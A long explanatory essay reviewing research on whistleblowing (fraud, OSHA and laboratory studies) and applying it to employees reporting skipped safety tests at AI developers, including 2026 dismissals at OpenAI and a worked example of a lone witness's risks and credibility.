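Activist short sellers bet that a company's share price will fall and then publish accusations against it, so they profit if people believe them. Brendel and Ryans studied how the targets respond and found that companies that opened internal investigations after such a report were significantly more likely to be delisted from their stock exchange later or to face enforcement by the financial regulator. This suggests that some of the short sellers had found real problems, even though they stood to profit from the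 accusations.

Motive matters more when readers have to take the speaker's word for a claim. Anyone can check Steven Adler's point about OpenAI's missing test results without trusting him. Coxon's claim that people building AI fear it could kill everyone has support from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. Coxon's judgement that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly depends more on what he saw there, so how long he worked there may matter more than the fact that he had a publicist. RedState says he had been there for about four months, while Townhall says less than two.

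## Statistical studies of whistleblowing in other industries

Fewer than 20 disclosures about AI developers are publicly well documented, and most concern OpenAI. That is too few to show statistically whether speaking out ruins careers or whether companies behave better afterwards. Researchers who study fraud and workplace safety have hundreds or thousands of cases. Sometimes a court or agency changed the rules for only some workers, which helps researchers distinguish cause from coincidence.

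Nearly all these studies are about reports of suspected law-breaking, so most of the people in them are whistleblowers in the legal sense.

### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits brought between 1996 and 2004, leaving out suits that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each case, they searched news archives to find out who first brought the alleged fraud to light.

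In 64 cases, the company itself exposed the problem. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. The employees' share may be too low, because a case would be credited to a journalist even if an employee had secretly tipped them off.

Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. This figure is often quoted, but it is based on only 17 people and partly on their own allegations, with no comparison to colleagues who knew about the fraud and kept quiet. Dyck and colleagues point out that people who speak up have presumably decided that it is worth the consequences, so those who stayed silent may have had even more to lose. The figure could also overstate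 the risk if journalists prefer stories about whistleblowers who were punished.

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can keep 15–30% of the money recovered. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% of the frauds in other industries.

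The main weakness of this result is that health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for heavy regulation and for flatter management structures, which let more employees see what executives are doing. They could not rule out every other difference, such as a stronger sense of duty among people who treat patients. A smaller share of suits was frivolous in health care than in other industries, so the prospect of a reward doesn't seem to have produced a flood of baseless claims.

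Congress gave employees of listed companies new whistleblower protections in 2002, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that these led to more reports. Their data end in 2004, so this is weak evidence that such laws don't work.

### Bigger rewards and later careers

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a stronger test of rewards, using more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that time, decisions by three appeals courts raised what whistleblowers could expect to gain. Each decision applied only to trial courts in that appeals court's region, so the researchers could compare the change in those courts with the change elsewhere over the same period. This method is called *difference-in-differences*. For example, if filings rose from 100 to 120 in the affected courts and from 100 to 113 in the others,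 the estimated effect would be seven extra filings.

The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Department of Justice investigated the average case for 36.5% longer, and the share of cases that settled rose by about 3%. The researchers conclude that the extra suits had merit. That seems likely, but one of the court decisions gave whistleblowers more power to negotiate settlements, which could have raised the settlement rate even if the cases were no better. Some people may also have filed in a favourable region instead of suing elsewhere.

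The share of whistleblowers who had reported internally first did not fall after the court decisions, although critics of rewards worry that employees will skip their managers and go straight to the government. The share was about half, according to an earlier paper by Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019).

Dey and colleagues then tracked up to 1,168 of the employees who had sued. More than a third said the company had fired them, and 21% of cases involved no retaliation. In a smaller group of 89 people with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to one that was as good or better. About a third changed industry. These figures may overstate how well whistleblowers recovered, because people whose careers collapsed are probably less likely to keep such a profile.

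In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos estimated whistleblowers' loss of income by matching each one with a colleague of the same gender and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower, a loss of 7.3% to 8.6%. Rank-and-file staff bore most of the loss, while middle and senior managers did not appear to lose much.

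The study's weak point is its measure of income, the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss.

Dyck and colleagues wrote in a 2010 summary that employees "seem to lose outright" from whistleblowing, whereas Dey and colleagues think the consequences are not particularly severe. Their findings are closer than these conclusions suggest. Both found that retaliation was common, but only Dey and colleagues could track a large group for years afterwards. Dyck and colleagues also studied big frauds that made the news, and a famous whistleblower may find it harder to start again than someone whose lawsuit few people heard about.

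Dey and colleagues estimate the expected reward at about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of the estimated income loss. This average is misleading because Heese and colleagues found that only 30% of cases settled, so most people who sue probably receive little or nothing. In three settled cases that Dyck and colleagues describe, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting five to ten years. An employee who speaks up needs to be able to get by for that long without knowing whether any money will come.

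### Having less to lose

Besides rewarding people who report, a government can reduce what they lose by reporting. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income workers lose if they are fired. American states set their own benefits, so benefits can rise in one state but not another. When benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, as you would expect if fear of dismissal had been keeping people quiet.

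An abstract for a seminar on the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise the number of complaints by 36.9%. This figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from the effect of partly offsetting the cost of losing a job to that of a fully protective law, which no country has.

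The main weakness of the result is that more generous benefits might coincide with more dangerous workplaces, for instance if a change in the local economy led to both. Complaints would then rise because there were more hazards to report. The researchers say they ruled out the possibility that the benefits themselves increased misconduct.

Fear can also deter workers from complaining about safety. The Upjohn Institute's *Workers' Willingness to Exercise Their Right to Complain to OSHA* (the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator) describes a project on two immigration enforcement programmes that reached different parts of the United States at different times. The researchers compared complaints and injuries at workplaces that employed Latino workers as the programmes spread. The full title of their 2021 working paper, *When Labor Enforcement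 and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, ends with the claim that deterring complaints "worsens workplace safety". Immigration enforcement could also have made workers more willing to accept dangerous tasks, so fewer complaints may not explain all of the harm.

### Whether news of one case brings more reports

*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) comes closest to measuring how publicity about one case affects people at other companies. OSHA's policy was to issue a press release only when the penalty for a violation was above a certain amount. Heese and Leonelli compared counties that had a press release with counties in the same state where an employer had broken the rules but the penalty was too small to be announced. They had records of more than a million tips, and their final sample covered 554 press releases between 2003 and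 2023.

After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. This was less than one extra tip per county and industry over six months, but about 400 across the sample. OSHA's inspections rose by 14%, and the number of violations it found rose by 21%.

Tips rose after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme, and the effect was stronger when a whistleblower had prompted the original case. The extra tips were about the same kinds of hazard as the publicised violation. Tips did not rise significantly when the news media ignored the press release, and the effect was concentrated in states with strong unions, where workers presumably had less reason to fear retaliation. The increase disappeared after about six months.

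Counties with large penalties also had worse violations, which people might have talked about even without a press release. There was no effect where there was no news coverage, which is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't decisive because editors tend to pick the worst cases. Other methods gave similar results.

Their estimate that the press releases prevented 144 injuries looks wrong. The calculation they give uses an effect of 0.48%, which produces between one and two injuries. It produces 144 only if the effect is 48%. The figures for tips, inspections and violations add up.

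These press releases announced that a regulator had punished an employer, so the finding is evidence that people report more when they see reports taken seriously. It doesn't show how employees react to news that a colleague has lost their job for speaking. A publicised dismissal could still discourage reporting, even though Heese and Leonelli found that these press releases encouraged it.

### How accused companies behave afterwards

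In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde (2017) used US government records of whistleblower cases to study whether an accusation changes the company. He requested records of retaliation cases from 2003 to 2010, according to *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*, an article by Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Compared with a control group, the accused companies misreported their finances less afterwards and avoided tax less aggressively. The improvement lasted at least two years after the year of the accusation.

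Wilde's explanation, quoted by Newswise, is that a complaint "puts management on notice" that regulators may look more closely. But some improvement might have happened anyway. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* reports that the accused companies had been much more likely than others to misreport before the complaints. Companies with unusually bad accounts in one year tend to have better ones later, even without a complaint. A control group corrects for this only if its companies looked equally bad at the start.

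Bowen and colleagues found that accused companies later had more restated accounts and shareholder lawsuits. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wilde, because restatements correct accounts from earlier years, and a company could be correcting old errors while making fewer new ones.

Call, Wilde and colleagues (2017), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, found that companies and employees paid higher penalties when a whistleblower was involved. Whistleblowers may have supplied better evidence, but they may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring higher penalties anyway.

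Most reports never reach a regulator. The National Law Review summarises data from 3,470 organisations that received more than 1.37 million internal reports in 2021, an average of nearly 400 each. In a 2020 study, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a large operator of company hotlines and found that companies whose staff used the hotline a lot later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements than companies whose staff used it little. This suggests that a company with many reports does not necessarily have many problems.

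Reports may help managers fix problems before anyone sues. Alternatively, well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, in which case getting staff to report more would not by itself reduce lawsuits. A low number of hotline reports is not reassuring, because the number depends on how willing people are to report problems as well as on how much goes wrong. Reports of retaliation nearly doubled in 2021, according to the same data, which could mean that companies punished more people or that more people complained about it.

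### Thirty cases collected for an AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, used older whistleblowing cases to ask how a government should design an office that receives tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the person's motives.

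Some figures are ranges because the sources lacked information. For example, 13 of the 30 people had clearly been worried about retaliation, and there was not enough information about another 12, so the true share is between 43% and 83%.

| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Reported while still employed there | At least 77% |
| First reported within a year of finding out | At least 67% |
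| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

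The figure for moral motives may be too high, since people like to present themselves as principled and reporters like to write about heroes. Beri and Baker say they allowed for this by comparing several accounts of each case. A separate study they cite, of people who had reported drug companies, also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives, even though those people could have earned large rewards.

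More seriously, the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded in some way and became famous. Beri and Baker accept that this probably explains the low figure for anonymity, because unnamed people rarely appear on lists of notable whistleblowers. Most people who described hurried testing at OpenAI did so anonymously. Most of the 30 also reported while they still worked for the organisation, so the sample provides little evidence about people who speak after they leave.

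The paper makes ten recommendations. The office should pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, and the fines should be large enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the law. Employers should be banned from retaliating, and people who receive violent threats should be offered witness protection. Four of the 30 had received death threats. The office should accept anonymous tips and protect its computers well enough to keep names secret. It also needs enough staff and money to process what it receives; the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. The remaining recommendations are to publicise the office, build trust in it, and advise people who are unsure whether what they saw was a violation.

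Only four of the people in the 30 cases used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the argument for rewards comes mainly from other research. Beri and Baker want AI whistleblowers to receive more than the 10–30% of a fine that the SEC pays, because they risk such lucrative careers. The recommendation to give advice fits AI particularly well, because an engineer may not know whether her company's safety framework required the test that her manager cancelled, whereas a bank employee usually knows that forged accounts are illegal.

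### What carries over to AI developers

#### Breaches that leave no accounts

Dyck and colleagues counted frauds using shareholder lawsuits that ended in settlements, and Wilde measured improvement using the accounts that listed companies publish every year. A skipped safety test may break no law and leave no record, so researchers can't build a similar list of cases or check whether a developer skipped fewer tests after someone complained.

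The OSHA studies are about safety, so they match AI lab disclosures better than the fraud studies do. But an inspector who receives a tip about an unguarded machine can usually go and look at it, whereas a safety test that a manager cancelled months ago leaves nothing to inspect except perhaps some messages. That makes it harder for a regulator to act on a tip, and employees who think nobody can act have less reason to send one.

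The fraud research is more useful when a developer falsely claims in writing that it ran a test, because the claim can be compared with the company's internal records. California's SB 53 also makes such a false statement illegal for the largest developers.

Dyck and colleagues concluded that employees expose fraud partly because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. This probably applies more strongly to AI than to finance. Investors and auditors can at least study a company's accounts, but very few people outside an AI developer see its safety tests, so outsiders are less likely to discover a shortcut if the staff say nothing.

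#### Rewards without fines

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise usually pays no fine, so there is no money to reward a whistleblower. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and gives whistleblowers no share. Even if California gave them 30%, the most they could receive for one violation would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk.

Rewards can be larger where a company has misled investors or defrauded the government. For example, a developer that sold a model to a federal agency and falsely claimed to have tested it might face a False Claims Act suit. A legislature could also pay rewards from a fixed fund instead of fines, but it would then have to decide how much to pay for a report about a skipped test.

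Dey and colleagues found that making an already generous reward scheme somewhat more generous increased lawsuits by 6.9%. We can't infer from this what would happen if a government introduced rewards in an industry that has none. The effect could be much larger, or it could be close to zero if the people who know about safety shortcuts are already rich or care mainly about the risks.

#### Easy to re-employ, but with a lot of equity

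AI researchers are in demand. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, and the finding that managers lost little income suggests that other senior people could recover too. But the field is small, and about a third of the 89 people whose careers Dey and colleagues traced changed industry for their next job. A researcher who had to do that might give up most of their pay. Someone who has angered one developer may still find work at a competitor, if the competitor isn't worried that they will disclose its practices too.

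Equity is the bigger difference. Higher unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an engineer with $2 million in shares. People should still report more when they have less to lose, which is the principle behind Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's result, but the protection would have to cover their shares. Jacob Hilton's statement that he signed OpenAI's agreement only to keep his vested equity is consistent with this. The 36.9% estimate does not apply to AI lab employees with equity, because it accounts for the loss of a job but not the loss of savings.

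Dyck and colleagues did look at employees' stock options, but to test whether staff with a stake in the company would expose fraud to protect its value. Grouping employees with investors at companies where the average holding was above $6,699 did not change their results. Kokotajlo's equity was worth about 300 times that amount, and OpenAI could have taken it away. A stake of that size seems more likely to keep people quiet than to lead them to report wrongdoing.

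#### News of punishment, but of the wrong people

Heese and Leonelli found that reports increased after workers learned that a regulator had punished an employer. No regulator appears to have publicly penalised an AI developer for a safety shortcut, but OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang in October 2026 made national news. If AI employees learn from what they see, they have so far had more reason to stay silent than to report.

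A first penalty under SB 53 would provide a better test. If reports from other developers rose in the six months after California announced a fine, that would resemble the OSHA result. Researchers would need monthly counts to detect such a rise. The effect Heese and Leonelli measured disappeared within about half a year, and a similarly brief rise would be easy to miss in the annual summaries California will publish from 2027.

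A fall in reports would be harder to interpret, because staff might be afraid to report or developers might be skipping fewer tests. Comparing the reports with problems that outside evaluators found independently would help distinguish these explanations. If staff reported fewer missing tests while evaluators found as many as before, fear would be the more likely explanation.

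## Experiments and surveys on who reports and why

Nobody knows how many employees have seen an AI developer skip a safety test and kept quiet. In laboratory experiments, researchers set up the wrongdoing themselves, so they can count the people who don't report it. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the reward for reporting, and pay participants real money based on their decisions.

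### How a whistleblowing game works

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran such a game with 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each session, six people played the public and the rest formed firms of three, with one manager and two employees. The game had four steps:

1. The members of each firm solved puzzles for shared pay, which was meant to create some loyalty.
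2. The employees earned money by adding numbers. Each correct answer also put money into a fund, half of which went to the manager and a quarter to each employee.
3. The manager could double the fund by solving harder problems or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each member of the public. The employees profited either way.
4. Each employee decided whether to report the manager if the manager broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public got nothing back.

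The employees made this decision before they knew what the manager had done, so the researchers got an answer from all 206 employees even though only about 8% of managers broke the law. The answers were binding, because the researchers picked one employee in each firm at random and carried out that person's choice.

The researchers then varied three things. Some employees received $5 for reporting, which left them $2.50 better off. In some sessions, members of the public could send a smiling, neutral or frowning face to anyone who reported. The public knew in only some sessions that the manager's law-breaking cost them money. The table shows the share of employees who reported.

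| | No reward, no faces | Reward only | Faces only | Reward and faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four comparisons. The exception was when the public knew about its loss but couldn't send faces, and the researchers can only speculate about why. They found no sign that a reward made employees worry about looking greedy to the public, though they had suspected it would.

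The prospect of public judgement made employees less willing to report when the public didn't know it had been harmed. When the public did know, the prospect of judgement increased reporting, but only if there was also a reward.

A safety shortcut is more like the top row, since people outside the company rarely know what risk a skipped test exposed them to. Someone who publicly discloses one today gets no reward and a lot of judgement, and only 9% reported in the version of the game with those conditions. But each percentage is based on an average of just 26 employees, so the difference between 9% and 19% could easily be chance.

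### Protection and the false reports it can invite

In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider studied what happens when an employer can dismiss the person who reports. They recruited 648 people at the University of Hamburg for six versions of a game. Each group of four had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who lost money if the employer misbehaved. Participants played 30 rounds, in new groups each round.

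An employee earned 40 points in a round, or nothing if the employer dismissed them. At 15 points to the euro, losing the job cost about €2.70, and only if the computer picked that round as one of the three that counted for payment. Employers had a reason to dismiss some employees anyway, because the available replacement was more productive, but they lost money if they dismissed an employee who was more productive than the replacement.

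The two main versions of the experiment had 120 people each. One gave nobody protection from dismissal, while the other protected anyone who sent a report, even if the report was false.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported when nothing had happened | 14% | 38% |
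| Less productive employees who reported when nothing had happened | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misbehaviour that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

The first row is good evidence that the threat of dismissal keeps people quiet. When employees had no protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported, even though this cost the employers money, but only 1% of those who didn't.

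Protection also brought many more false reports, especially from employees who expected to lose their jobs. Prosecutors, who paid a small cost for each investigation, then looked into a smaller share of reports. As a result, protection did not improve detection, and employers misbehaved about as much as before.

False reports were only part of the reason. In another version of the game, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misbehaviour. False reports became rare, and the remaining reports were slightly more reliable than in the version without protection, but prosecutors investigated only 79% of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how reliable reports are when they know the senders are protected.

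The 81% figure is a poor guide to what AI staff would do. False reports carried no penalty in this game, whereas California's SB 53 requires reasonable cause. Few AI researchers are so unproductive that they would need a false report to keep their jobs. When Mechtenberg and colleagues removed the employer's reason to dismiss less productive staff, whistleblower protection roughly doubled the reporting of real misbehaviour. Some employers then misbehaved less, though false reports were still common.

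The prosecutors' behaviour is a more useful warning for AI policy. Protecting more employees by law could lead to more reports without exposing more safety shortcuts if officials take each report less seriously.

### When colleagues saw the same thing

Several people usually know when a company cuts a safety test short, and each may expect somebody else to report it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) tested it with a game in which one player offers to divide a pot of money among the others. Some of the others are insiders who know how big the pot is, while the outsiders don't and may reject an offer that looks unfair.

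Insiders had a selfish reason to reveal the size of a small pot, because outsiders might otherwise reject a fair offer that looked stingy. They had nothing to gain from revealing a large pot, so only concern for the outsiders could explain why they did.

About 60% of insiders revealed the size of a large pot when only they could do so. When a second insider could also reveal it, the share fell to 20%. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, so adding a second insider made it less likely that anyone would tell the outsiders. The chance would rise above 60% again only with five insiders, assuming each was still 20% likely to speak. With small pots, where speaking up also paid, there was no such drop.

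This may help explain why so few people have described the rushed tests at OpenAI, although many must have known about them. But colleagues at a real company can also agree to speak together, as the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter did, and doing so may make it easier to speak.

### What small stakes and strangers leave out

A student in Santa Barbara gave up $2.50 to report, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. The harm in the games was only $1 per person, but some AI employees think lives are at stake. Real employees have more to lose by reporting and more reason to report, so it is unclear whether they would report more or less often than the students did.

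The participants were also mostly strangers, identified by numbers, who could go home after an hour or two and never meet again. The puzzles meant to create loyalty had a small effect. In a later test of cooperation, firm members averaged about 124 on a scale from 110 to 170, compared with 119 for members of the public, who had not worked together. An AI researcher, by contrast, may have worked for years with the people she accuses, and may share their friends and need their references.

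Employees in the games also knew for certain what counted as misbehaviour, which AI staff often don't. The games are better evidence that rewards, protection and other witnesses can affect reporting than of how large those effects would be at an AI company.

### What AI company staff think of their reporting channels

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. *AI Companies*, AIWI's public appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that a large share of interviewees did not know or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would be used against them. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" from using official channels. At least one former insider said that managers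 automatically learned when someone took training on how to report.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how many held each view. The accounts show that distrust exists at some developers, but not how common it is. AIWI also campaigns for better protection, so people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to it.

There are reasons for the distrust. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee later sued. The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI began its campaign.

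AIWI also runs an anonymous online survey, developed with Coventry University, for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The short version takes about five minutes and a longer one adds ten. The questions cover which concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns, and which channels they know of. AIWI promises to publish a report, but its recruitment page does not give the number of respondents or the response rate.

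The survey has to keep out impostors without identifying anyone. AIWI recruits through channels where it has some idea who people are, and asks about small details that only insiders should know. It tells participants that it collects no metadata, but also that it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey to spot bad-faith answers. It may mean only that it stores nothing that could identify them, but the apparent contradiction might well lead nervous engineers to quit the survey.

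The people who answer may not be typical, because angry employees have a reason to take part and the most frightened may stay away. Without a response rate, it is hard to tell which problem is worse. Every question is optional, including the one about employer, so AIWI may be unable to separate OpenAI's staff from Anthropic's.

### Fear, experience and behaviour

General workplace surveys have larger samples, but many ask whether employees are afraid to report. Corporate Compliance Insights' *84% of Leaders Expect Effects From AI Regulation Over Next Year* (2026) reports that one in three employees fear retaliation if they report misconduct. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees, run by a company that sells AI. Three in ten employees said they didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour, whereas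 90% of executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The survey covered ordinary businesses rather than AI developers, but the gap is a reason to be cautious when an executive says internal channels work well.

Fewer surveys ask people who have reported something what happened to them. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a 1996 article by Near and Miceli that found retaliation rates of 6% to 38%, far below the 82% that Dyck and colleagues found among named employees who exposed big corporate frauds. Both could be right, because most workplace reports concern smaller matters and never reach a newspaper or a court. An AI employee's risk may be closer to the lower figures when asking a manager about a missing test and closer to the higher one when giving the story to a newspaper. Both sets of figures are old, and neither covers AI developers.

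Fear of retaliation doesn't show what a person will do, since someone may expect it and report anyway. Someone who tells a pollster that she would certainly report a cancelled test also risks nothing by saying so. The decisions in Butler and colleagues' game are somewhat better evidence because they could cost money. Even so, the employees were only deciding in advance what to do in a situation that might arise, and a report took effect in just three of the 103 firms.

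### Did the October 2026 dismissals frighten colleagues?

A week after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three warned in an open letter that the firings were already having a chilling effect. KJZZ reports that Wang wrote on X that the lesson for everyone still at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". She added that people at the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three.

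*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by AIWI's founder and two co-writers, points out that OpenAI had signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals. The accord included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as Korbak had been doing with METR.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for speaking up. Even if that is true, staff may still have been afraid to speak up, because a chilling effect depends on what employees believe. Such fear wouldn't prove that OpenAI had retaliated.

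Employees may also have drawn different lessons from the dismissals depending on which explanation they accepted. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, partly because they were weak and differed from person to person. An employee who agrees might stop criticising the company's safety work even in private. One who believes OpenAI was punishing leaks might be more careful with outsiders but still speak freely to managers. That chilling effect would be narrower, and OpenAI might even welcome it.

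In a laboratory experiment in Hamburg, productive employees reported less when they could lose their jobs for it, which makes it plausible that fear deters some reporting. But those players faced the risk themselves, and the experiment did not test how people react when they see a colleague dismissed.

#### The disclosures that followed

People kept speaking in public after 1 October. David Robinson's essay appeared two days later, former employees of AI companies testified in New York on 5 October, and Shaya Zarkesh published his letter to Anthropic's staff in November. All of them had already left their jobs, so they no longer risked dismissal, and Robinson had probably written most of his essay before the firings. The anonymous sources for Axios's November report are better evidence against a general silence because they included current staff, though perhaps few from OpenAI.

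Public disclosure can rise while reporting inside the company falls. Suppose that 100 employees notice a safety problem in the three months before a dismissal. Forty tell a manager, two tell a journalist and 58 tell nobody. In the three months afterwards, another 100 notice a problem, and 20 tell a manager, six tell a journalist and 74 tell nobody. The number who told anyone would have fallen from 42 to 26, but the public might conclude that staff had become bolder because newspapers would have three times as many sources.

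This could happen because people who distrust the internal channel go around it. The delay between internal warnings and outside disclosures could have a similar effect. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that three-quarters of the people the Commission rewarded had first raised the problem inside their organisation. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring also raised it internally first. A burst of disclosures in the autumn could therefore come from warnings that managers ignored in the spring, even if employees had since stopped giving new ones.

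#### The records that would settle it

In a rough count published in its newsletter, AIWI identified 16 cases in about a year in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists, with examples running to February 2026. Applying the same rules to the months after October would reveal little because the numbers are so small. Sixteen cases a year is an average of four every three months. Even if the true rate never changed, about one three-month period in eleven would have one case or none by chance. Extra press attention after the Hugging Face breach could also have raised the count.

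Internal records would be much more useful:

- the number of safety concerns that OpenAI's staff raised each month from the start of 2026, and the share raised anonymously
- the same numbers from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to account for news that affected the whole industry
- how often safety staff contacted METR and other outside researchers
- how many problems monitoring systems and outside evaluators found without a tip from staff
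- how many people left or were dismissed within a year of raising a concern

If reports at OpenAI halved after 1 October while the other figures held steady, that would be strong evidence of a chilling effect. The comparison should start well before July, because the breach may have caused a surge of reports that would have faded anyway. It should also allow for OpenAI's pause on work with its most capable models, which may have left staff with fewer tests to raise concerns about.

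AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. None of the six AI developers that AIWI compared did so. OpenAI should already have at least some such statistics from the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires.

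## When one former employee holds the only record

Monthly counts of reports would show whether OpenAI's staff have stopped making reports, but not whether a particular report is true. Checking a report requires a record of the event, such as a dated test log or a manager's message cancelling a test. Sometimes the only record is one former employee's memory or a page of her notes.

Suppose Nadia, the invented tester, heard her managers cancel a test the company had promised, in a meeting where nobody took minutes, and the others in the room have forgotten it or won't talk. If the story gets out, the company will know it came from her. Outsiders will have only her word against the company's. If she supports it with documents, the company may sue her over them. If these risks persuade her to keep quiet, nobody else will report the cancelled test.

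The calculations below use invented numbers to show how these four costs work and how they change when eleven colleagues remember the same meeting. They are not estimates for any real company.

### Being the only suspect

Suppose Nadia has $2 million in vested equity, and that a company which has settled on a suspect makes that person's shares worthless half of the time. If twelve people could have talked and the company picks one of them at random, her expected loss is:

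$2 million × 1/2 × 1/12 ≈ $83,000

If only Nadia could have talked, the company doesn't have to guess, and her expected loss is $2 million × 1/2, or $1 million.

The total expected loss is $1 million in both cases. With twelve possible sources, the eleven who said nothing bear most of it, and Nadia may feel bad about that. Eleven times out of twelve, the company would be punishing someone who had kept its secrets, so it also has a reason to hold back that it wouldn't have with only one suspect.

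Real employers look at who opened a file, who complained at the time and who left on bad terms, rather than guessing at random. If such clues lead the company to Nadia half the time, her expected loss is $500,000 even with eleven other possible sources. Those other sources therefore protect her much less if she objected to the cancellation at the time, as a conscientious tester would have.

A journalist can leave a former employee's name out of an article, but the lab can still identify her if she was the only person who knew. She could ask the journalist to leave out the date and the name of the model, so that the story could be about any of several launches. That would protect her but remove the details that readers could check.

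### One person's word

Suppose an outsider thinks at first that there is a 30% chance that the company skipped the test. Suppose also that Nadia is five times as likely to give her account if it is true as if it is false. (She might be mistaken, or have a grudge.) The outsider can update by turning the 30% into odds and multiplying:

- odds before her account: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
- odds after it: 0.43 × 5 = 2.14
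- probability: 2.14 / (1 + 2.14) = 68%

A second account that is just as reliable and independent of the first multiplies the odds by five again, to 10.7, which is a probability of 91%. With only the first account, the probability is 68%. At that level, a newspaper might report that a former employee made the claim, but it couldn't responsibly report the cancelled test as a fact.

The second account raises the probability this much only if it is independent. If the colleague heard the story from Nadia, the account adds nothing and the probability stays at 68%. If the colleague was in the room but has since compared memories with her, the account adds a little. For example, if the colleague is 1.5 times as likely to give that account when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 76%.

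A company's denial is also evidence, though usually weak. Suppose a company that skipped the test would deny the claim 60% of the time, and an innocent company would deny it 90% of the time. The denial then lowers the outsider's estimate from 68% to 59%. It should not return the estimate to 30%, because a guilty company would probably have denied the claim too.

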